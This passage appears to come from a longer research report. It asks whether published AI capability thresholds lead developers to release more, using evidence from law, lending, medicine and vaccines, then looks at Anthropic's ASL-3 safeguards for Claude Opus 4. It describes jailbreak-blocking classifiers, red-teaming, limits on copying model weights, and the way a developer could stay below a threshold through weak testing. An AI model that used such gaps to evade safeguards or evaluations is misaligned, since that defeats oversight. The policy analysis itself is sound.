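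But the effect could be tiny. If fear of blame made up only 0.02*c* of the cautious developer's cost, removing it would raise its cut-off from 40 to about 43. Nobody knows how much of any real developer's caution comes from fear of blame.

### The case for a strict threshold, and its price

The example seems to favour a strict threshold. A threshold of 30 has no safe-harbour effect, because even the cautious developer was willing to go further. As before, though, a stricter threshold needs a larger penalty (7 at 30, compared with 4 at 60).

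Still, a strict threshold can produce more restraint overall than a moderate one, even when the bold developer breaks the strict threshold and would have kept to the moderate one. With a penalty of 4, the bold developer stops at 60 under either threshold, but the cautious developer stops at 30 under the strict threshold and at 60 under the moderate one.

This depends on the penalty staying at 4 however often the bold developer breaks the threshold, which seems unlikely. The first breach might be a scandal, but by the fifth, journalists would probably have stopped covering them, and other developers might have concluded that nobody takes the threshold seriously. The example also leaves out the good that models between 30 and 40 might have done for the public. Under a strict threshold, both developers would hold these models back, though even the cautious one considered them worth releasing.

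Companies also have little reason to choose a strict threshold. When Anthropic published its first policy, it told business customers that the policy would not change current uses of Claude or disrupt the availability of its products. It compared the policy to the safety testing that car and aircraft makers do before releasing a product. This was reasonable to tell customers, but it shows that a company can use a threshold to reassure people about the products that the threshold permits.

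There is some evidence that Anthropic's early thresholds were lenient. IAPS's *Responsible Scaling*, a comparison of company policy with government guidance, used a range of maximum risk from 0.01% down to 0.00000001% a year, measured before any safeguards. It concluded that Anthropic's thresholds probably permitted more risk than the top of that range. This conclusion is rough, because converting a description of a capability into an annual probability takes a lot of guesswork. But if it is right, a developer that treated everything below those thresholds as acceptable would accept more risk than the guidance implied.

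### Why uncertainty can make firms too careful

The safe-harbour argument resembles an older one about the law. Firms often don't know exactly what conduct a court will consider reasonable, so some take more care than the law requires. A clearer standard would let them reduce that extra care.

In *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, Calfee and Craswell (1985) worked out when this happens. They returned to the subject in a law and economics journal article, *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (Craswell and Calfee 1986). One of their examples is a railway whose engines throw sparks that may set fire to neighbouring fields. The railway chooses a level of risk *x*, which it can raise by running more trains or spending less on spark arresters. That level of risk brings the railway a benefit *B*(*x*) and imposes an expected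 harm *L*(*x*) on the farmers.

If the railway knows the court's standard, and must pay for all the harm when it exceeds that standard, it takes exactly as much risk as the standard allows (provided the standard is at the socially best level). If it doesn't know the standard, its expected gain is

*P*(*x*) = *B*(*x*) − *F*(*x*)*L*(*x*)

where *F*(*x*) is the probability that the court will set the standard below *x* and hold the railway liable.

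Uncertainty pushes the railway in both directions. It might escape liability altogether, which encourages it to take more risk. But each reduction in risk also lowers the chance that it will have to pay anything, which encourages it to take less. Let *x*\* be the socially best level, where a little more risk would gain the railway exactly as much as it would cost the farmers. The railway's incentive to go beyond *x*\* is

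[1 − *F*(*x*\*)]*L*′(*x*\*) − *F*′(*x*\*)*L*(*x*\*)

where the primes mark rates of change. The first term is the temptation to gamble on escaping liability and the second is the reward for playing safe. If the second is larger, the railway is more careful than it should be.

For example, suppose *B*(*x*) = 2*x* − 0.01*x*² and *L*(*x*) = 0.01*x*², so the socially best level is 50. Suppose also that the railway considers every standard within the stated range equally likely.

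| What the railway knows about the standard | Risk it chooses |
|---|---|
| It is exactly 50 | 50 |
| It is between 40 and 60 | About 44 |
| It is between 0 and 100 | About 55 |

Moderate uncertainty makes the railway too careful, and removing that uncertainty would lead it to take more risk. Even a clear standard of 45, stricter than the average it had expected, would lead it to take slightly more risk. Its expected gain would also be higher, at about 70 instead of 65. This fits Baker and Raskolnikov's observation in *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* that large, well-advised corporations will accept less favourable rules as long as the rules are clear. A developer might therefore welcome a threshold that looks strict and still release more because of it.

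The excess caution arises because even a slight breach makes the railway liable for all the harm. Calfee and Craswell also considered a rule under which the railway pays only for the harm beyond what the standard would have allowed. The second term then disappears, and uncertainty can only make the railway less careful. AI developers are probably closer to the first case, because if a model helped someone cause a disaster, the public would be likely to blame its developer for all the harm, not just the part caused by exceeding the threshold.

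But great uncertainty has the opposite effect, as the last row of the table shows, and AI developers face great uncertainty. Few people could say, even roughly, how capable a model must be before the public or a court would consider its release unreasonable. If developers are taking advantage of that uncertainty, a clear threshold would make them more careful. *Probabilistic Compliance*, a law article that sets out an alternative to this kind of analysis, also concludes that firms tend to take more compliant positions when uncertainty is lower. The theory therefore shows that a clear threshold could make a developer less careful, but not that it usually would.

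A railway subject to a vague law has to worry about how a judge will interpret that law after a fire. Vagueness gives an AI developer less to fear, because the developer usually decides for itself whether its model has reached its own threshold. It could get much of the protection of a published standard and still interpret that standard in its own favor.

Calfee and Craswell consider excess caution wasteful because the railway gives up trains that are worth more than the damage they would cause. On that view, a threshold that leads an overly cautious developer to release a useful model does some good. This argument is less convincing for catastrophic risks, because a developer can't pay for damage beyond its assets and so may give too little weight to a disaster that would far exceed them. Fear of blame might partly correct for that neglect, in which case a threshold that removed the fear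 would do harm.

### Evidence from households and doctors

People can move towards a standard from above or below, as an experiment on electricity use found. For *The Constructive, Destructive, and Reconstructive Power of Social Norms* (2007), Schultz, Nolan and colleagues read the meters of 290 households in San Marcos, California, and left messages on their doors. Each message gave the household's recent electricity use, the neighbourhood average and some tips for saving energy. For half of the households, chosen at random, a researcher also drew a happy face if the household had used less than the average or a sad face if it had used more.

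The table gives average use in kilowatt-hours per day, before the first message and in the week after it.

| Message | Heavy users | Light users |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbourhood average only | 21.47 → 20.25 | 10.38 → 11.27 |
| Average and a face | 20.63 → 18.91 | 10.34 → 10.58 |

Among households that saw only the average, heavy users cut their consumption by about 6% and light users increased theirs by about 9%. The happy face seems to have prevented most of that increase. Three weeks after a second message, the light users who saw only the average were still using about 1 kWh a day more than before. The heavy users were using about 1 kWh less, but that difference was no longer statistically significant.

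The experiment is less conclusive because every household received a message. A household that used unusually little electricity in the first two weeks, perhaps because the family was away, would probably have used more in the next two anyway. The faces are a better test because the researchers assigned them at random. A rough calculation from the reported figures suggests that chance could explain the difference between the two groups of light users in the first week, but is less likely to explain the difference over the longer period.

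Much larger programmes have since sent households similar comparisons, usually with some sign of approval for low use, and light users have not increased their consumption. In an American programme, the heaviest tenth of users cut their electricity use by 6.3% and the lightest tenth by 0.3%. It is less clear that the approval kept light users from consuming more. In the American programme, households just inside a more favourable category behaved much like those just outside it. But when an Italian energy company gave its customers between one and three thumbs-up symbols, getting the third led light users to cut their consumption slightly.

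A capability threshold indicates what is acceptable, as the happy face did, rather than what is average. The happy face may have worked because it gave light users a reason to stay where they were. A threshold gives a cautious developer no such reason, because stopping at 20 earns the same approval as stopping at 59.

Householders also had no reason to fear blame, and that fear is supposed to drive the safe-harbour effect. Doctors have reason to fear it because patients can sue them for malpractice. American courts traditionally judged a doctor's care by local customs, but many states gradually switched to a national standard. If doctors adjust their practice to avoid blame, treatment in those states should have moved towards the national pattern.

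*The Impact of Medical Liability Standards on Regional Variations in Physician Behavior* (Frakes, 2013) found that after a state adopted a national liability standard, the gap between its rates of various treatments and diagnostic procedures and the national rates shrank by 30–50%. Patients' health did not change measurably. *Do Physicians Respond to Liability Standards?* (Frakes and colleagues, 2015) reported that local surgery rates also moved towards national rates, especially in rural counties.

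This is better evidence for the safe-harbour argument than the electricity experiment, because it concerns professionals who face blame for serious harm. It suggests that changing the standard can change what they do, even with the same patients and training. But at least half of the gap remained, so the example above probably exaggerates by moving the cautious developer all the way to the threshold. Malpractice law, unlike these thresholds, is binding, and a doctor can get into trouble for doing too little as well as too much. Nobody sues a developer for failing to release a model, so a cautious one has less reason to move toward the threshold.

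### The argument among AI researchers

No published study appears to have measured whether capability thresholds lead cautious AI developers to release more. Such an effect would be easy to miss, because a release that a threshold made the developer comfortable with looks like any other. Delays caused by a threshold are easier to notice, since the developer has a reason to explain them and journalists may report them.

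Researchers could get some evidence by showing people who work on release decisions a set of test results for an imaginary model, telling a random half that the model is below a published threshold, and asking everyone whether they would release it. The answers would be hypothetical, but they would show whether the threshold made people more comfortable releasing the model.

Participants in the debate over Anthropic's first policy came close to arguing that a threshold can lead a cautious developer to release more. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each with its own required safeguards. Anthropic planned to test its models every time their effective compute, a measure of training that accounts for better methods, grew fourfold. It also aimed for a safety buffer equivalent to a sixfold increase in effective compute.

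In an online discussion of Anthropic's policy, a commenter writing as a member of its staff quoted the company's account of what would happen if the plan worked. Anthropic would train models that only just triggered the test for the next level but remained slightly below the capability that actually worried it, then pause unless the safeguards for that level were ready. The company therefore expected its models to end up close to the threshold.

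This is expected of a company that wants to build the best model its rules allow, and it isn't evidence of a safe-harbour effect. Anthropic might have trained equally or more capable models without the policy. Supporting the safe-harbour argument would require evidence that the company would otherwise have stopped earlier. The commenter also pointed out that Anthropic had deliberately chosen conservative thresholds, and that it didn't expect the first models that triggered the next level's tests to pose serious risks without further improvement.

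Another participant in the online debate took METR's example of a good policy to mean that a developer would keep scaling and deploying until its own team found a dangerous capability, then add just enough controls to make the model fail at the dangerous task. The critic objected that these controls could be minimal and brittle and still satisfy the policy. A defender of such policies replied that he was not advocating this.

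The complaint matters because most thresholds trigger safeguards rather than a halt. Imagine a cautious developer that would have added a filter on biology questions once its models scored 40 on a capability test. If a published threshold requires the filter only at 60, the developer may wait until then, because the filter annoys legitimate users and nobody expects it yet. It would release the same models on the same dates, but those scoring between 40 and 60 would lack the filter.

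Other critics worry that the policies make companies look better than they deserve. *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* calls the phrase "responsible scaling" misleading and suggests "catastrophic scaling" as a better name if a developer can't rule out a 1% risk of extinction. If the name alone makes outsiders less critical, a developer could face less blame without becoming any safer. But the essay doesn't show that the label changed any developer's release decision.

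A common threshold could also lead a cautious developer to release less than it otherwise would. Anterola and colleagues warn that without common minimum thresholds, companies may reduce risk inconsistently and start a race to the bottom in safety standards. If that is happening, less careful rivals will soon push the cautious developer's private cut-off above 40, and a common threshold at 60 might keep it from reaching 70 or 80. The safe-harbour argument assumes that the developer would stay cautious without the threshold, which may be too optimistic.

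### Stricter internal limits and minimum standards

A nonbinding threshold does not oblige a developer to release a model that falls below it. A company can publish a threshold of 60 and keep an internal limit of 40. If its leaders are cautious because they fear the harm itself, they have good reason to keep the lower limit.

Keeping the stricter limit may become harder, though. Before the threshold existed, the developer's leaders could tell investors that they were waiting until they knew a model was safe. Now they have to explain why they are giving up revenue from a model that meets the published standard. A company with firm leaders and patient investors could probably still keep its stricter limit, but one that is short of money might not.

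Another reply is that whoever writes the threshold can describe it as a minimum standard. They could state that a model below the threshold may still be too dangerous to release, and require the developer to explain why it considers the release acceptable. This would address the cause of the safe-harbour effect, because a developer could no longer defend a bad decision just by saying that its model was below the threshold.

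Requiring a developer to publish its reasons would probably do more than requiring a disclaimer, because critics could examine the reasons, while a disclaimer is easy to write and easy to forget. The reasons would need to cover factors that the threshold ignores, such as how many people will use the model and whether they can remove its safeguards. A developer could still fill the document with boilerplate, and no evidence yet shows that either a disclaimer or published reasons would affect how much blame people assign.

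Outsiders could also praise developers that stop early, much as the researchers in San Marcos drew happy faces for light energy users. A safety index could give a higher grade to a company that added safeguards at 40 than to one that waited until 60. Companies would have to disclose enough for graders to determine when they added safeguards and how capable their models were at the time.

Several thresholds might work better than one. A framework could require basic filters at 30, stronger ones at 50 and a halt at 80, so that a developer between 30 and 80 could not claim to have no obligations under it. The cautious developer in the earlier example might still release models up to 66.7, but it would have to add the stronger filters to anything above 50. If it would have held those models back without the framework, the effect on public safety depends on how well the filters work.

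## What happened when other fields published nonbinding limits?

Financial and medical regulators have sometimes published numerical limits as guidance, and researchers could see what companies did near them. In lending, they have thousands of cases to compare. Researchers can look for bunching, an excess of cases just within a limit, and for leakage, the movement of a restrained activity to companies the limit doesn't cover.

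### Leveraged loans and six times earnings

A leveraged loan is a loan to a company with a lot of debt relative to its income, often because a private equity firm has borrowed money to buy it. In the early 2010s, the US bank regulators at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) became worried that banks were making too many of these loans on careless terms.

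The *Interagency Guidance on Leveraged Lending*, issued by the OCC, Federal Reserve and FDIC in 2013, compares a borrower's total debt with its EBITDA (annual earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortisation). It says that debt above six times EBITDA "raises concerns for most industries". For a company with EBITDA of $100 million, that threshold is $600 million of debt.

The regulators stated that they were not adopting the guidance as a rule, so a bank broke no law by lending at seven times earnings. But ignoring the guidance was still risky, because the same regulators examined the banks' loans. They warned that weak controls could contribute to a finding of unsafe and unsound banking, which can lead to formal penalties.

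In November 2014 the regulators answered questions about the guidance. According to the Federal Reserve's *Frequently Asked Questions for Implementing Interagency Guidance on Leveraged Lending*, six times earnings was not a "bright line", though loans above it might get additional scrutiny. In other, tougher answers, the regulators said they had already criticised banks for making loans that deserved a poor risk rating from the start, and that they expected banks to apply the guidance even to loans they planned to sell.

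Sooji Kim, Matthew Plosser and João Santos, of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, examined the effect of the 2013 guidance on leveraged lending in *Did the Supervisory Guidance on Leveraged Lending Work?* (Liberty Street Economics, 2016). They counted new term loans from 2011 on and classed a loan as leveraged if its interest rate was at least 2.5 percentage points above LIBOR, a benchmark rate. Leveraged lending peaked around the first quarter of 2013, when the guidance appeared, and then declined. Its share of all corporate term lending also fell, which suggests that companies hadn't simply stopped wanting loans. The largest and most closely supervised banks cut their leveraged lending the most.

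In a fuller paper in 2017, the same three economists found that the large banks responded only after the clarifications of November 2014. The later date is more convincing, because the blog post relied mainly on when the totals changed direction, evidence they acknowledged was suggestive rather than definitive. It also fits the recollection of LSTA, the loan market's trade association, that "publicized punishments" in 2014 persuaded bankers to conform more strictly. If so, the published number had little effect by itself for a year and a half, and banks responded once they saw that the regulators were serious.

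Kim and colleagues identified risky loans by their interest rates and didn't test whether banks avoided going above six times earnings. Their results show that banks cut back on a type of lending that the regulators disliked, but not that loans bunched just below six.

Banks could also change how they measured earnings. Loan documents often define EBITDA generously, for example by adding savings that the borrower expects to make after a merger. A company with $700 million of debt and $100 million of earnings has debt of seven times EBITDA, but adding $20 million of expected savings lowers the ratio to 5.8. The regulators said that examiners would criticise such additions when they lacked reasonable support.

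### Where the lending went

Nonbank lenders, such as private equity firms, increased their leveraged lending while the banks reduced theirs. The regulators had no direct authority over these firms. Nonbanks also borrowed more from banks over the same period, possibly to fund the new loans, so some of the risk may have returned to the banks indirectly.

One way to measure leakage is to divide the increase in lending by unrestrained lenders by the reduction among restrained ones. If the guidance led banks to lend $10 billion less and nonbanks to lend $6 billion more, leakage would be 60%, and total leveraged lending would still fall by $4 billion. But if the nonbanks borrowed $5 billion of their $6 billion from banks, the banks would shed much less risk than the drop in their own leveraged lending suggests.

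No such percentage is available for the real case, partly because nonbank lending would probably have grown anyway. Investors wanted higher returns when interest rates were low, and banks faced other new rules after the financial crisis. When the OCC and FDIC (2025) withdrew the guidance in December 2025, they blamed it for a "significant drop" in banks' share of the market and a matching shift to nonbanks. Their claim is weaker evidence than the earlier research because they were justifying abandoning the policy.

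The guidance had been in legal trouble since 2017. A senator asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, whether the regulators should have sent it to Congress. GAO concluded in *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act to Interagency Guidance on Leveraged Lending* (2017) that the guidance was a general statement of policy but still counted as a rule under that act. The regulators therefore should have submitted it to Congress, which could then have rejected it, but they never did. The finding did not make the guidance binding on banks.

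Supervisors then appeared to relax. In early 2018, the head of the OCC told bankers they could make the leveraged loans they wanted as long as they kept their banks safe. In September, the regulators stated publicly that guidance doesn't have the force of law. By November, the Federal Reserve was reporting that the share of large new loans going to companies with debt above six times earnings had passed its 2007 and 2014 peaks.

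This sequence supports the idea that banks had responded mostly to the regulators' attention, since the number never changed. It isn't conclusive, because investors were also eager to buy risky loans in 2018. Industry critics also complained that examiners kept enforcing the guidance after the 2017 finding, according to Mayer Brown's *Leveraged Lending Guidance Withdrawn by OCC and FDIC* (2025). The Federal Reserve had not joined the withdrawal when White & Case's *Comptroller of the Currency and FDIC withdraw from Interagency Leveraged Lending Guidance* appeared.

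### Commercial property and bank capital

The same regulators had tried something similar with loans on commercial property, such as offices, shops and building sites. The OCC, Federal Reserve and FDIC's *Concentrations in Commercial Real Estate Lending, Sound Risk Management Practices* (2006) set thresholds relative to a bank's capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses. A bank attracted regulators' attention if its construction and land loans reached 100% of its capital, or if its commercial property loans as a whole reached 300% of capital and had grown by at least half in three years.

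These marks worked more like capability thresholds than the six-times mark did, because crossing one triggered a check on the bank's safeguards. A summary for bankers, OBA's *Joint Guidance on Commercial Real Estate Concentrations*, explained that the guidance imposed no absolute limits. Examiners would check whether a bank above the marks had adequate capital and risk management for the risks it was taking. A bank could therefore stay above 300% if it had good controls, or get below it by raising capital, without reducing its lending.

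The regulators also wrote that a bank below the thresholds was not in a "safe harbor" if it showed other signs of danger. A similar disclaimer might stop a cautious AI developer from treating a result below a capability threshold as permission to release a model.

In *Assessing targeted macroprudential financial regulation*, Bassett and Marsh (2017) compared banks above the thresholds with other banks, controlling for differences in the banks' condition and the economy around them. After regulators proposed the guidance in January 2006, property lending at the banks above the thresholds grew more slowly than those differences could explain. Their business lending also tended to grow more slowly, while their household lending grew faster.

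The property market collapsed soon after the guidance took effect in December 2006, which makes it hard to isolate the guidance's effect. William Bassett and Blake Marsh raised this problem in the title of their earlier slides, *Cause or Effect* (2012). Banks with the most property loans had the most to lose from the collapse, and many would have cut back even without the guidance. Adjusting for local economic conditions helps, but a bank's managers may know that the building projects they finance are failing well before the economic data show it.

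The evidence from other kinds of lending is ambiguous. Faster household lending would be expected if banks were moving away from the loans that examiners were watching. Slower business lending is harder to explain that way, and suggests that some of these banks were simply short of capital. But a bank that wanted to reduce its ratio might also have slowed other lending to build capital, so the guidance could have caused both changes.

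The regulators' 2013 review, *An Analysis of the Impact of the Commercial Real Estate Concentration Guidance*, found that 23% of the banks above both marks failed during the downturn, compared with 0.5% of those below both. This is good evidence that the regulators chose a sensible measure, but it makes the marks' effect on lending harder to establish, because banks with such different chances of survival would probably have behaved differently without any guidance.

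It also shows that a well-chosen limit can come too late. Many banks were already above the limits when the regulators published them, and a bank can't quickly get rid of half-built housing estates in a falling market.

### The credit score of 620

American lenders use a credit score called FICO, which runs from 300 to 850, to judge how likely a person is to repay. In the mid-1990s, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages from lenders, advised lenders to be more cautious with borrowers who scored below 620. No law prevented lenders from lending below that score, but 620 became a rule of thumb across the industry, including among lenders that never intended to sell to either company.

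The score allows a much cleaner test than the bank guidance does. People who score 619 and 621 are almost equally risky, so if lenders treated them alike, their loans should perform about equally well. Any sudden change in loan performance at 620 must come from something people do because of the number.

In a 2010 paper, Benjamin Keys and colleagues looked for such a jump among subprime mortgages (home loans to people with poor credit) made between 2001 and 2006. They focused on loans whose borrowers had given little proof of income or assets, because the lender's own checks mattered most for these loans. There were about twice as many of them just above a credit score of 620 as just below it, a clear case of bunching. The loans just above 620 also defaulted around 10–25% more often than those just below.

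Keys and colleagues thought the reason was securitisation, in which lenders sell mortgages to investors in bundles. Investors used 620 as a rough test of quality, so a lender could sell a loan at 621 more easily than one at 619. A lender that expects to sell a loan soon has less reason to telephone the borrower's employer. The jump also shrank in Georgia and New Jersey while those states had strict laws against predatory lending, which suggests the lenders had been responding to incentives.

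Ryan Bubb and Alex Kaufman disputed this explanation in 2014. Using data that included loans the lenders had kept, they found that the number of loans and the default rate both jumped at 620, even where lenders were no more likely to sell loans above that score. In their view, lenders had adopted the advice from Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac as an internal rule about which applicants to check more carefully.

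Under their explanation, lenders can be acting sensibly. An extra check costs a lender roughly the same for every applicant but catches more bad loans among riskier ones, so a lender might check only applicants below some score. Published advice makes 620 an obvious choice. The lender then turns away more of the bad risks at 619 than at 621, so loans just above the line default more often than loans just below it.

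The two papers disagree about securitisation, but both conclude that lenders were less careful with borrowers who scored just above 620, a cutoff that had been published as advice. This is probably the closest thing to a direct measurement of the safe-harbour effect, with the borrower's score corresponding to a model's test result.

The number didn't necessarily make lenders less careful overall. Suppose a lender using the rule of thumb spends one hour on each applicant above 620 and three on each applicant below. If the lender would otherwise have spent two hours on everyone, the rule reduced care above the line. If the lender would otherwise have spent one hour on everyone, the rule only added care below it. The jump at 620 would look the same in both cases, and neither paper can show what lenders would have done without a published number.

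### COVID-19 vaccines and 50% efficacy

In June 2020, before any company had tested a COVID-19 vaccine in a large trial, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published guidance on how well a vaccine should work. Its estimated efficacy should be at least 50%, meaning that vaccinated people in the trial fell ill at no more than half the rate of people who received a placebo. Because a trial can get a good result by luck, the FDA also wanted the lower end of the range of plausible values to be above 30%.

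The FDA labelled the document's recommendations nonbinding, but a company could not sell a vaccine in the United States without the agency's permission. Companies such as Pfizer and Moderna therefore designed their main trials to show that efficacy was above 30%. The World Health Organization and Brazil's drug regulator, Anvisa, also used 50% as a minimum.

Two vaccines then had results almost exactly at the threshold. The Chinese company Sinovac developed CoronaVac, and the Butantan Institute, a public research centre in São Paulo, tested it on Brazilian health workers. The German company CureVac tested its vaccine in Europe and Latin America. The table uses the full results that the researchers published later.

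| | CoronaVac in Brazil | CureVac |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated efficacy | 50.7% | 48.2% |
| Range of plausible values | 36.0–62.0% | 31.0–61.4% |
| Cases among vaccinated people | 85 | 83 |
| Cases among people given a placebo | 168 | 145 |
| Vaccines already authorised there when the result came out | None | Four |
| What happened | Authorised within a week | Withdrawn after about four months |

The two results are statistically indistinguishable. By a rough calculation, two more cases among vaccinated people would have taken CoronaVac below 50%, and three fewer would have taken CureVac above it. Both vaccines met the FDA's other condition, since the lower end of each range was above 30%.

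The efficacy figure also depended on what counted as a case. In early January 2021, Butantan announced that CoronaVac was 78% effective, counting only cases that had needed some medical treatment. Five days later it announced an overall figure of 50.38%, which included people with very mild symptoms. The vaccine was about 84% effective in a Turkish trial. Anvisa authorised CoronaVac for emergency use on 17 January.

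CureVac announced an interim efficacy of 47% in June 2021 and a final efficacy of 48% two weeks later. In October it withdrew its application to the European Medicines Agency (EMA). Its vaccine narrowly missed the threshold and the other narrowly met it, but that doesn't by itself show that the threshold decided both cases.

The timing suggests that missing the 50% threshold did not decide CureVac's withdrawal. After the miss in June, the company continued with the European review and argued that the vaccine worked better in people aged 60 and under, with 53% efficacy. When it withdrew, it said that the EMA would not begin its main assessment until early 2022, so approval could come no sooner than the second quarter. By then, CureVac expected to have a better vaccine in late-stage trials with its partner GSK.

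Competition is a better explanation. Europeans could already get the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines, which had shown around 95% efficacy in their trials. The comparison was a little unfair to CureVac, because new variants that had hardly existed during those trials caused almost all the cases in its own. But a result of 51% would still have left CureVac well behind the same rivals. The EMA did say that it still had questions about the vaccine's modest efficacy and manufacturing quality, but it could have asked the same questions at 51%.

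The 50% minimum may have mattered more in Brazil, where Anvisa had adopted it. People there had no authorised vaccine and were dying in large numbers, so even a modestly effective one was valuable. If CoronaVac's result had been 48%, Anvisa would have had to either refuse the only doses at hand or publicly make an exception. The result met the minimum, so Anvisa didn't have to choose. Only two vaccines had results near the minimum, in different countries and five months apart, so nobody can say what Anvisa would have done.

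The guidance probably had its largest effect before any trial had produced results. It set out what companies would have to show, so they could choose the size of their trials and define success in advance. A company that has registered its test and its pass mark finds it much harder to change either after seeing the data.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

In three of these cases, an authority with real power backed the nonbinding limit. Bank examiners could mark down a bank's loans, and a drug regulator could keep a vaccine off the market. Even then, the largest banks seem to have waited for signs of enforcement before cutting leveraged lending. An AI developer whose threshold isn't backed by a supervisor has less reason to respond than those banks did. The poor record of voluntary environmental programmes without outside audits is consistent with this.

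The credit score is the exception. Lenders adopted the 620 threshold even for loans that would never go to Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac, because it saved them from deciding for themselves which borrowers to check. Evidently, a threshold can spread without enforcement if following it is convenient. For AI, this suggests that thresholds are more likely to help companies plan than to restrain one that wants to release a model.

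Mortgage lenders kept lending on both sides of the 620 credit score cutoff, but how carefully they checked borrowers differed between the two sides. An AI developer might similarly release the same models with or without a threshold, but spend less time testing a model that seems to fall just below it. A study that counted only delayed and cancelled releases would miss this safe-harbour effect.

Measurement is a bigger problem in AI than in any of the four cases. A separate company calculates a borrower's FICO score, and a bank reports its capital to the government on standard forms. Vaccine researchers count infections without knowing who received the placebo. Lenders still found ways to inflate EBITDA, and CoronaVac's measured efficacy varied by almost 30 percentage points depending on how researchers defined a case. An AI developer that evaluates its own model has even more room to get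 a result on the side of the threshold it prefers.

Careless testing also tends to hurt a vaccine maker but help an AI developer. A vaccine has to score above its threshold, and a badly run trial, such as one that mistakes other illnesses for COVID-19, will usually make a good vaccine look worse, so the company has a strong incentive to test properly. An AI model has to score below its threshold for a dangerous capability, and a badly run test tends to make the model look less capable than it is. A developer could therefore stay under the threshold without dishonesty, just by not trying very hard to find out what its model can do.

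Bunching among AI models would be almost impossible to detect for now. Keys and colleagues could compare loans at 619 and 621 because there were so many, but AI has far too few cases for that. The evidence will look more like the vaccine case, with a few prominent decisions that each have several possible explanations. CureVac's withdrawal became easier to interpret because a public record showed when it missed the threshold, what it did next and what its rivals offered. Anyone judging an AI release would need the same information.

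Leakage could be harder to contain in AI than in lending. The regulators could see that nonbanks were borrowing from banks, because banks have to report their loans. They could also have pressured the banks over those loans. A developer that publishes its own threshold has no comparable way to pressure companies that ignore it.

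## What did AI developers do when models reached their thresholds?

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have all released models that reached a published threshold or came worryingly close to one. For five of these models, the companies published enough information for outsiders to compare the threshold's requirements, the test results and the company's response.

In four of the five cases, the company first acted while its model was in the grey zone, where a developer cannot show whether a model is above or below a threshold. Anthropic and OpenAI treated these models as if they had crossed the threshold, although they could have used the uncertainty to avoid its consequences.

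### Claude Opus 4

Before May 2025, Anthropic released all its models under ASL-2, the baseline level of its policy. The next level, ASL-3, applied to any model that could significantly help people with a basic technical education obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic explained at the launch of Claude Opus 4 that ASL-3 also applied if the company had not yet determined that a model was far enough below this threshold.

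Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model before Claude Opus 4, was far enough below the threshold not to need stronger protections, but it had improved on some weapons-related tasks. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company then decided to give its next top model, Opus 4, those protections even if it hadn't established that the model needed them. Opus 4 did clearly better than 3.7 Sonnet on some of the tasks, and some outside red-teamers thought its performance was different in kind from that of any model they had tested. Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker model from the same generation, didn't come near the threshold.

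Anthropic released Opus 4 under ASL-3 before it had determined whether the model required those protections. The main new safeguard was a set of classifiers, separate language models that check requests and answers in real time and block a narrow range of harmful content. At first, they blocked only content about biological weapons. To train them, Anthropic described prohibited, borderline and harmless uses, then generated artificial examples of each.

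Anthropic's classifiers mainly target universal jailbreaks, strategies that reliably get a model to answer a long series of forbidden questions. The company's advisers had told it that making a weapon is slow and error-prone, so a malicious user would need repeated help, and a single leaked fact would matter much less. Anthropic also paid outsiders to find universal jailbreaks. It limited how fast data could leave the systems that held the model's weights, because a thief would have to copy a very large file.

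The safeguards had costs. They used extra computing power and blocked some legitimate questions, so Anthropic let vetted organisations apply for exemptions.

Anthropic called its decision precautionary, but its policy left it few alternatives. It had not ruled out the threshold, so it could either add the safeguards or hold the model back until it finished testing. It also noted that testing takes longer as models approach a threshold. Preparing the safeguards early therefore probably let Anthropic release Opus 4 sooner than it could have otherwise. The threshold changed *with what safeguards* the model came out, but Anthropic's account gives no sign that it delayed the release or reduced the audience. (Anthropic also changed the policy's text shortly before the launch, which a later section covers.)

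### Karnofsky's account from inside Anthropic

Outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic would have built the same filters without a policy. Holden Karnofsky, who wrote the Carnegie primer, was in a better position to judge because he had worked on the policy full-time at Anthropic since January 2025. He gave his view in February 2026.

Karnofsky believes that Anthropic would not have made its models as resistant to jailbreaks, for the dangerous uses that the classifiers cover, without something very much like the policy. Researchers prioritized the classifiers largely because of pressure from the policy. The policy also helped coordinate the teams that had to keep the classifiers running and the partners that offered Claude on their own platforms. The Responsible Scaling Officer, an executive, had a reason to be involved in all their decisions, such as which customers deserved exemptions.

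The policy also made the filters harder to weaken after the launch. Anthropic had published a report on why its safeguards were good enough, and when employees proposed a change or a new exemption, colleagues often pointed out that the company would have to explain it in the next update. This is a small example of the embarrassment mechanism, since the policy didn't forbid any particular change but made each one a little more awkward.

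Anthropic had said that it might remove the ASL-3 protections if Opus 4 turned out to be below the threshold. More than nine months later, the protections were still in place. After considerable work, including a randomised trial, the company could not make a compelling case that the risk was low or that it was high.

Karnofsky has more mixed views on the policy's effect on security. He thinks it led Anthropic to expand its security work faster and concentrate on protecting model weights, but he isn't sure the company should have focused on weights so much. He worries that it neglected duller improvements that would have protected it against a wider range of attacks. Employees also disagreed about what ASL-3 security required. Some thought it meant that even a sophisticated insider with authorised access should be unable to steal the weights, which Karnofsky considers unrealistic in the time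 available. Others had a lower standard in mind, which Anthropic would probably have met without its new limits on outgoing data.

He has an obvious stake in this. He helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023, led the work on version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, and was defending that version when he wrote. Version 3.0 dropped the implied promise to pause and relied more on public goals. His praise for the jailbreak work supports that change, because he attributes most of the policy's force to everyone knowing that the leadership had publicly committed to a goal. His criticism of the security work also supports it, because he blames goals that were unclear or out of reach.

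Still, he describes specific decisions he saw and doesn't claim that everything worked. He isn't even sure the jailbreak work was worth the effort. His account is good evidence that the threshold affected Anthropic's safeguards, though it would be stronger if somebody without a stake in the policy had confirmed it. He doesn't claim that the policy kept any model from the public.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro

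Google DeepMind calls its capability thresholds critical capability levels and sets an alert threshold well below each one. Under version 2.0 of its framework, an alert means that a model may reach the critical level before the next round of tests. Karnofsky's primer recommended this kind of buffer.

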